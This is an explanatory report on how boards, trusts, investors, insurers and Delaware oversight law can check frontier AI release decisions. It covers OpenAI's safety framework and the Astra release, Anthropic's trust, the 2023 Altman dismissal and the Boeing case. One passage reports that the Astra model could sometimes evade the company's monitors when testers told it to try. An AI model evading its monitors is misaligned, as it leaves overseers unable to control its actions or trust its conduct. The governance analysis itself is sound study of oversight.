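# Boards, investors, insurers, auditors and customers as checks on AI release decisions

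## How release decisions are made and what an outside check needs

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time. At present, the person who decides whether a new model is safe enough to use usually works for the developer. The decision also matters to many people outside the company, because a model that writes software can also help to attack it, and developers themselves plan for accidents that could kill thousands. Directors, shareholders, lenders, insurers, auditors, large customers and rival developers are outside management but have some influence on the decision. An outside actor is a check on a release if it can change, delay or stop the release, or make it more costly.

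### What a developer decides

In the most familiar kind of release, customers use a model that runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can later tighten the safeguards or switch the model off, though it cannot undo what users have already done. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives up that control. Anybody can copy the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

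Putting a model to work inside the company is also a release decision, and outsiders rarely see it. Internal use is substantial at OpenAI, which in mid-August 2026 counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. A model with strong hacking abilities can do damage from the developer's own network before any customer uses it, and the best-known incidents of 2026 arose during testing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

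Most large developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before release. The company's central promise is to add protections of a stated strength or hold the model back if tests show a dangerous capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development among their shared features.

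*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores alone don't prove much, because they measure what companies wrote down, not what they do, and older industries had decades to develop the practices on the list. The wording is better evidence of how firm the promises are. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and most left it unclear who could veto a release. A California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

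### One company's process

OpenAI is clearer than most about who decides. Its rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which on the public evidence was still in force in November 2026. In May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties, it described the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document refers readers to the older one for the details of deployment decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026) described the same chain of decisions in *As Anthropic Goes Public* on 19 November. OpenAI plans to revise the framework. It promised in August to "evolve" it, and at the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a text to codify its newer practices.

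Version 2 applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to changes such as publishing weights that make earlier risk reports out of date. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under it: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys one. A "Critical" model opens a route to harm that has no precedent, so safeguards must be in place while the company is still developing it. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (For its legal duties OpenAI uses a much lower bar, which includes a single incident with more than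 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.)

Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could extract. They compare the scores with levels set in advance and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts. This process involves a good deal of judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored above the preset level on three of four biology tests. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative, and it classed the model as High as a precaution.

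For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers how harm could occur, the protection against each type of harm, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or narrower terms of access.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and can demand reports and reverse a decision.

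OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Several companies have similar rules, which Stelling and colleagues worry could let standards fall across the industry.

Astra put the process under strain. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, which no earlier model had reached. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run. It also said the new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The large run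 restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

So a company's own process can slow a release, at real expense. But the launch came 27 days after the first suspicion, and OpenAI made every judgement along the way. One of those judgements was about a known weakness. OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI had also written in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It seems not to have done so, and announced the new safeguards in blog posts instead. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI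 had disbanded the team behind the framework, its preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

### Four conditions for a working check

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an off switch offers little protection unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use it, and something to lose if they don't. Independence and having something to lose are closely related, because people whose pay depends on a launch lose by opposing it. Combining the two leaves four conditions for assessing any outside actor: information, authority to act, something to lose, and time to act before the decision is irreversible.

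Little information reaches people outside the company. OpenAI's advisory group sees the full reports, but the public gets a version that OpenAI may redact or summarise. An insurer or pension fund that reads only this version sees only what OpenAI chose to disclose. Outside evaluators test a model when OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it and testing is "available and feasible".

A board can reverse a release decision. A lender or a customer can only withhold money, which makes a release more costly but doesn't forbid it, and an evaluator without a contractual right to block a release can only warn or publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a formal power to stop a release unproven if nobody has ever used or tested it. They would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, but developers do not generally publish that number.

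Having something to lose makes an outside party a better check only if the possible loss gives it a reason to be cautious. An investor that would lose a great deal from a six-month delay and little from a disaster will use whatever information and authority it has to speed up the release.

An outside check needs time to act before the release, and this is the condition most easily overlooked. Anyone who wanted to influence the Astra release had less than four weeks, even if they heard of the problem on the first day. When a company publishes a model's weights, the chance to influence that release ends once the file is online. Courts and insurers mostly act after the harm. They can still affect a release, but only through what managers expect them to do later, and the strength of that effect depends on how much the company itself stands to lose.

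### Why a firm may release when society would wait

In an invented example, a firm has a finished model. Releasing it now is worth V = $3 billion more than waiting for better safeguards, but adds p = 1% to the chance of a disaster that would do H = $1,000 billion of harm, nearly all of it to outsiders. The firm can pay at most A = $100 billion, which is everything it has.

For society the expected loss from releasing now is p·H, or $10 billion. That is more than the $3 billion gain, so society would wait. (This treats V as the whole benefit of an early release. If the public would gain more than another $7 billion from having the model sooner, release would be the right choice.)

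The harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision. If the law never made the firm pay for it, the firm would count it as zero. Liability is supposed to correct this. A firm that expected to pay the full $1,000 billion would face the same $10 billion expected loss as society and would wait. But no court can collect more than the firm has, so its expected loss is p·min(H, A), which is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is less than $3 billion, so the firm releases. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so liability does not fully deter it.

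With these figures, society would want to wait whenever the added risk exceeds 0.3%, while the firm would wait only above 3%. The firm would need more than $300 billion at stake to wait at 1%. Once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay, even a disaster ten times worse would not change its decision.

Insurance can make this worse. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $100 billion for a premium that stays the same whatever the firm does. The firm's expected loss from an early release falls to zero, so any gain makes it worthwhile for the firm. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. If the insurer charged $1 billion more for early release, the firm would face the same expected loss as it did without insurance, but the other $9 billion of expected harm would still fall on outsiders. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance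 Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. A firm that expects a government rescue also has less reason to be careful.

Real managers care about more than expected profit. In September 2026, several heads of frontier developers said that progress was too fast, but that none of them could slow down alone. In terms of the example, they were saying that much of V, the value of releasing now, comes from keeping customers who would go to a rival during a delay.

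### Private checks and their critics

People who favor private checks alongside regulation start from how little anyone knows about the risks. Rules written early may target the wrong dangers, and by the time the dangers are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that markets handle this uncertainty better because many parties gather information, try different approaches, and revise prices and requirements as they learn. Insurers in other industries have set a precedent by enforcing private safety codes, auditing their customers, paying for safety research and even lobbying for stricter regulation. Investors and customers can also set terms for developers abroad, where their own governments can't regulate. And some private actors, especially directors, already hold powers over the company that a legislature would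 have to grant to a new regulator.

The doubters point to the same actors' incentives. Insurers have at times underpriced risks to win market share, and have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout records these failures alongside the successes, and thinks useful cover for AI catastrophes is unlikely to appear without a carefully designed legal mandate. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect no restraint from investors, who in their view have rewarded speed without accounting for risk. They cite an outside estimate that Anthropic entered into agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years, and money committed on that scale pays off only if development continues. Another worry is that lawmakers will put off writing rules if they believe private parties are already managing the risks.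 The example gives the doubters some support, because an investor can lose no more than its stake and an insurer no more than its policy limit, so neither has a financial reason of its own to care about harm beyond that.

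## Boards and trusts with the power to refuse a release

Directors choose the chief executive and, unlike most outside actors, can order the company to hold a model back. Whether they would do so depends a good deal on who appointed them and who can replace them. At most companies, shareholders do both. Anthropic and OpenAI have, in different ways, given much of that power to bodies that exist to protect a public mission.

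### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and running advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

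The board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who should have no financial interest in the company, fills four of them. A general vote of shareholders fills the other three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote. Each of these powers comes with its own class of share. The classes appear in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before the listing:

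| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The co-founders, through a jointly owned company (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
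| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy, as Anthropic states in its filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google, the largest outside owners, held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, but their shares carried no votes (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

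The founders decide by majority how to use their Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. This would happen slowly because the board would split into three groups with three-year terms, as Dastin and Kerber of Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

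The founders also have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. According to Lichtenberg, each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. However, each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and a majority of them appoints each new trustee after notifying the board's nominating committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on the committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the board, and the trust's share puts Anthropic in that group.

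On paper the trust has a majority, but it seems to have had all four of its directors in place for only a few weeks in the spring of 2026. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three in early October: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, a month after Narasimhan joined. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for about five months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on anything, including a release.

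Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, but any empty trust seat would still leave the two groups with equal numbers of directors. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, the trust could count on only three directors.

### Whether the trust can stop a particular release

Reports conflict on whether the trust can block important decisions. Shortly before Anthropic published its filing, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust could, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But in the filing Anthropic gives the trust no vote on general shareholder matters, only the power to elect and remove its directors. Anthropic also explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management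 or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. Under the charter that applied before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. According to loops, the notice was probably meant to let the trust act through its directors. The trust could block a decision that way without having a veto of its own. It is unclear whether any of its agreements with the company give it more power than that.

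Suppose that Anthropic's managers want to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can advise against the release, since Anthropic says their role includes advising the board and the company's leaders. They can also try to persuade the four directors they elected to vote against it. If those directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others. Most companies have nothing like this power, but it is slow to use. Finding a new director can take months, as the long vacancy after Kreps left suggests, while a release may be days away.

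The trustees would also need the question of whether to release a model to reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for this in the prospectus. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a designated officer made the decision and informed the board and the trust before going ahead. A board told at that stage can object, but it has to act quickly, and management has already approved the plan.

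Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, both held trust seats, so the trustees chose the two directors with the closest view of safety. How far the committee can intervene in a release is unclear. If it can only report to the full board, the outcome again depends on whether the trust has four votes there.

### How the trust could lose its powers

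It is also unclear who can remove the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Yet loops found nothing in the charter Anthropic adopted in September that let shareholders override the trust. Under that charter, shareholders could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

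Earlier charters set different requirements for changing the trust's provisions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one that required a set level of shareholder support and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the four chosen by the trust.

The listing seems to have created a new way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can do so by acting together. This would explain why Anthropic issued employees a separate class of shares, with no claim on profits and a vote on only a few matters. It is unclear what majority the founders and employees need, and whether outside investors must also agree.

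The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote. If Anthropic counts the majority needed to remove the trust across that whole vote, outside shareholders can reach at most 49.9%, so they cannot remove the trust without the founders. If the threshold were two-thirds, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they already own, in addition to their special share.

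Before the listing, the obvious danger to the trust was a group of investors who wanted faster growth. Now the founders matter most, and the trust might one day oppose their release decisions. In such a dispute, the founders would be judging their own decision. A defender could reply that they set up the trust, have publicly committed to its purpose, and may well guard it better than a pension fund would.

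KSL reported that even if the trust's share passed to someone else, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public purpose. That requirement does more to protect the purpose than to settle any one decision, because directors can honestly disagree about whether a release serves humanity.

### The argument over independence and secrecy

Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a group of experts to gain, over time, the power to elect most of the board, according to the lawyers who designed the trust with the company (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

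The best argument for the trust is that its trustees don't lose money when a launch slips by six months, unlike nearly everyone else with power over a frontier developer. The trustees also appoint their own successors, so an impatient investor can't replace them just by buying shares.

However, a trustee who gains nothing from a launch also loses little by staying quiet, apart from reputation. Frazier called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to pick the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both seem possible at once, since people who share the founders' worries about AI may take warnings seriously but find it hard to believe that the founders have misjudged one.

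Critics also question whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in June 2026, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty at the listing. Anthropic names AI safety first among the fields it wants trustees to know, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

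That criticism is partly fair. Trustees can hire advisers, and somebody who has run a central bank through a financial crisis has experience of acting on bad news before the evidence is complete. But part-time trustees, at least two of whom run other organisations, would probably struggle to find time to question a technical safety report in the few weeks before a release. The membership also changes quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, was no longer a trustee in October.

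The sharpest complaints are about secrecy. The main worry in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, is that anyone who read the trust agreement would see at once that the trust has no real power. The post also includes a side remark that the drafters could have left the trust without practical power unintentionally, because it is meant to oppose people with enormous incentives, which is difficult to arrange. Outsiders can't rule this out without reading the agreement. loops also wanted Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

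These writers had no evidence that the unpublished terms were bad, and the filings for the listing have since answered some questions, such as how trustees join and how long they serve. But an unpublished term could matter more than all the published ones, for instance if it allowed some group to dismiss the trustees at short notice. If the agreements match Anthropic's public description of them, the company would lose little by publishing them in full.

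### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven. OpenAI has put part of this arrangement into a written agreement with a government.

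The same month, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state and had been reviewing the restructuring. The memorandum confirms the foundation's power over directors. Stokel-Walker reports that it also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

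That last power is unusual. OpenAI's managers cannot overcome the committee's objection by showing that a model passed every test in the safety framework, because the committee may decide that the tests or thresholds were wrong. The committee can also act without first removing a director or dismissing anyone. Of the formal powers described here, this one comes closest to a veto over a particular release.

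The weakness of these powers is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. They are largely supervising themselves, and their power to remove the company's directors is largely a power to remove each other. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends heavily on the value of its stake in the company.

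OpenAI has made some concessions to this worry. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can learn of a planned release in time to object. He also has the technical background that critics say Anthropic's trustees lack. Kolter and Christiano can raise objections, but they cannot carry a vote on the foundation's board alone.

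OpenAI can't change the memorandum alone, which makes it harder to undo than a promise in a blog post. But OpenAI could ask the state to relax the terms. One critic told Fortune in June that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so if the structure made it hard to list the company at a good price. The strength of the committee's veto therefore depends partly on how a future attorney general would respond to such a request from a very large employer.

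Outsiders can do little to judge how the arrangement works in the meantime. Aprill pointed out that the law requires companies like OpenAI to disclose very little about their governance. The public knows that the committee may halt a release, but not how often it meets alone, what it reads, or whether it has ever asked management to change a date.

### Founders and ordinary boards at other developers

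Other large developers have no comparable body. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the owner of xAI. This kind of founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

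The boards of these companies can still refuse a release. But at Meta and SpaceX the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, so directors who blocked a model he wanted would be defying the person who can replace them. At Alphabet, control is somewhat separate from management, because Page and Brin sit on the board but no longer run the company.

Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling owner, so its directors don't depend on a single founder's approval. They do face yearly elections, in which shareholders who dislike losing sales can vote against them. In all four companies, a safe outcome depends on whether the people in charge want one, because nobody outside management has both the power to stop a release and a specific duty to put safety first.

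### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has shown that a board's formal power can be much greater than its real power. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary. Its investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no right to choose the board, and nobody had the legal power to overrule its decision.

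The board's removal of Altman lasted four days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Their departure would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Many of them also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

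The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman to stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, reported in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Trust and safety are harder to separate in the account of Helen Toner, one of the directors who left. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's new board rejected her criticism and pointed to the review.

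Even if the review is right about the motive, Toner's story about ChatGPT illustrates that a board cannot refuse a release it first hears about on social media, whatever powers it has. A board that has long been denied information may have no strong response left except dismissing the chief executive.

Firing Altman was also the most drastic step the board could take. Holding back one model for a few weeks would harm employees and investors far less, and they would have less reason to revolt, especially if the directors could point to a specific danger. In 2023 the board never explained its decision in detail, which made it easy for staff to side with Altman. The episode therefore doesn't prove that employees would defeat a board over a safety decision. But a board's power to halt releases ultimately depends on its power to dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order, and most of the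 directors who tried to remove Altman lost their seats.

OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and won by threatening to quit. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they now also have Class E shares. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, a future revolt at Anthropic would have a legal procedure to follow, provided the founders joined it. That procedure would be useful if the trustees behaved recklessly, but employees could also use it to overturn a justified refusal, since those who hold stock lose money when a valuable model isn't released.

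### Known effects on releases

There is little public evidence that a board or trust has changed a release. The best candidate is Anthropic's 2026 release of Claude Mythos, which the company limited to selected organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's trustees had advised on the release. This suggests that they knew about the model early enough to give an opinion, an opportunity Toner and her colleagues did not have with ChatGPT.

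The episode is weaker evidence that the trust can restrain the company, because the trustees gave advice rather than refusing the release, and managers who were already worried about the model may have chosen a limited release anyway. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Anthropic's leaders wanted a wide release, the trustees objected, and the plan changed. No such case is publicly known, nor is any case in which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee used its authority to halt a model.

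These bodies may still have had influence. Managers may drop a risky plan because they expect directors to object, and then there is no vote to report. But outsiders would also see no refusals if the directors never objected to anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want to know how many decisions changed after a challenge, and that number could help outsiders tell the two cases apart.

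## What the law requires of directors

A board may have the power to refuse a release but no legal duty to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so any such duty comes mainly from Delaware law. Delaware judges rarely hold directors liable for a risk that turned out badly, though they are somewhat more willing to do so when the directors never tried to find out about the risk.

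### Why risky decisions seldom lead to liability

Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors made a decision in good faith, on adequate information, and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. To overcome that presumption, shareholders have to show a conflict of interest, bad faith, gross negligence in gathering information, or a decision that no sensible person could have made. The rule exists because companies have to take risks to earn anything, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out will find it hard to be fair to the directors who took it.

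Procedural rules also protect directors. When directors' conduct costs the company money, the claim against them belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can bring the claim on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, only if they give specific reasons why the board can't judge the matter impartially, for instance because most of its members might have to pay. Any money the shareholders win goes to the company. People hurt by the product have to sue separately, and their injuries count in a derivative suit only as far as they cost the company money.

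### The duty to oversee

The oversight duty dates from a 1996 ruling on Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge, William Allen, reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them in time. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

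Delaware's Supreme Court settled the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

Most claims fail because the board had some kind of oversight system. The Delaware courts dismissed claims against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and of General Motors, whose conduct had led to customers' deaths. In the General Motors case, the shareholders argued, in effect, that the board should have had a better system.

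*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was different because the board seemed to have no system. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Listeria tests at the company's Oklahoma plant had been coming back positive increasingly often for more than three years. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Directors had heard some good results, but the minutes contained no sign that they had heard the bad ones.

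Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. A lower court accepted this defense, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected it. The court said that following the regulations showed only that management was meeting routine requirements, and that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that made little besides ice cream. Directors have wide freedom to design a monitoring system, but they have to try to put one in place.

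### The Boeing 737 MAX case

Two years later, Judge Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). She had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial tested them.

According to those allegations, Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model, and none of them asked how its larger engines would affect safety. The engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor of a type that often failed. Staff could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no link to the directors. None of the directors' five committees was responsible for aircraft safety.

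On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing and the regulator each analysed the risk after the crash and found it unacceptable unless the company changed the software. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, nevertheless told the directors that the fleet was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional for directors. At a two-day meeting in December they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February they postponed any investigation of their own. About two weeks later another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

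Zurn let the case against the directors continue both because they had no system for monitoring safety and because they had ignored the warning from the first crash. Boeing argued that the board had tracked the regulator's certification of the plane, but Zurn replied that directors had done so to monitor production and sales. She also found evidence that they knew their oversight fell short. After the second crash, one director proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and safety, and recalled that another company's board had opened every meeting with the subject. The lead director falsely told newspapers that the board had considered grounding the fleet after the first crash.

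Zurn dismissed a separate claim that the board had let Muilenburg leave with about $38.6 million in unvested shares. She reasoned that the directors might reasonably have wanted to avoid a damaging public quarrel. Because they had made a decision, the business judgment rule protected it, however unattractive it was.

The parties settled for $237.5 million, which Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the pension funds that sued, described as the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in the Delaware court. The directors' insurers paid Boeing that amount, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management (2021). HeraldNet's *Insurers for several current and former Boeing board members will pay millions* reported that the directors admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing themselves. The settlement covered about 1% of Boeing's costs, which the company had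 estimated at more than $22 billion.

The other terms may have mattered more for safety. Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation or safety experience, keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and give employees an ombudsperson for at least five years. Its chief safety officer also had to report to a committee of the board.

### Two boards facing a dangerous model

Suppose staff at a frontier developer find that a model can substantially help someone make a pathogen. Management releases the model without telling the board, somebody uses it in an attack, and the company loses much of its value. Shareholders then discover that the board had no safety committee and never received the results of dangerous-capability tests.

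This looks a lot like Blue Bell. The directors couldn't rely on the company's published safety framework, because it wouldn't show that they had monitored anything themselves. They would have a better argument that the model's dangers were an ordinary business risk, like Citigroup's mortgages. Ice cream and aircraft were subject to detailed safety rules, and the courts treated oversight partly as a matter of legal compliance, whereas AI developers have had few such rules to break. California's law on safety frameworks weakens this argument, and a judge would probably be unimpressed by it if the company publicly warns of catastrophic misuse. No published ruling seems to have decided the question.

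Even a minimal oversight system might protect the directors. If a committee had met every quarter and heard a ten-minute summary, shareholders could argue only that the system should have been better, and that argument failed in the General Motors case.

A board that receives the full results, questions the staff for an afternoon and approves the release is in a much safer position. If the directors honestly think the safeguards will hold, they will almost certainly owe nothing, even if they are wrong and thousands of people die. They could be liable if they knew the release was illegal, because directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. They could also be liable if they ignored the results, as Boeing's directors allegedly ignored the first crash.

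Directors who knew nothing of a release's danger could therefore face liability, while directors who knew a great deal could be protected for the same release. This odd result gives directors a legal reason to ask for test results, but hardly any reason to hold back a model because of them.

### Who pays and what shareholders can find out

Directors rarely pay damages for carelessness because most company charters exempt them through an exculpation clause. The law firm Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* explains that such a clause cannot cover disloyalty, which includes acting in bad faith. Oversight cases therefore depend heavily on what directors knew. When a case settles, the directors' liability insurers usually pay, as Boeing's did.

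In March 2025, Delaware passed a law, SB 21, that made these suits harder to prepare. Court rulings had led several prominent companies to move their legal home to other states, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Revamps Its General Corporation Law* (2025). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. SB 21 mainly protects deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, and few release decisions are of that kind.

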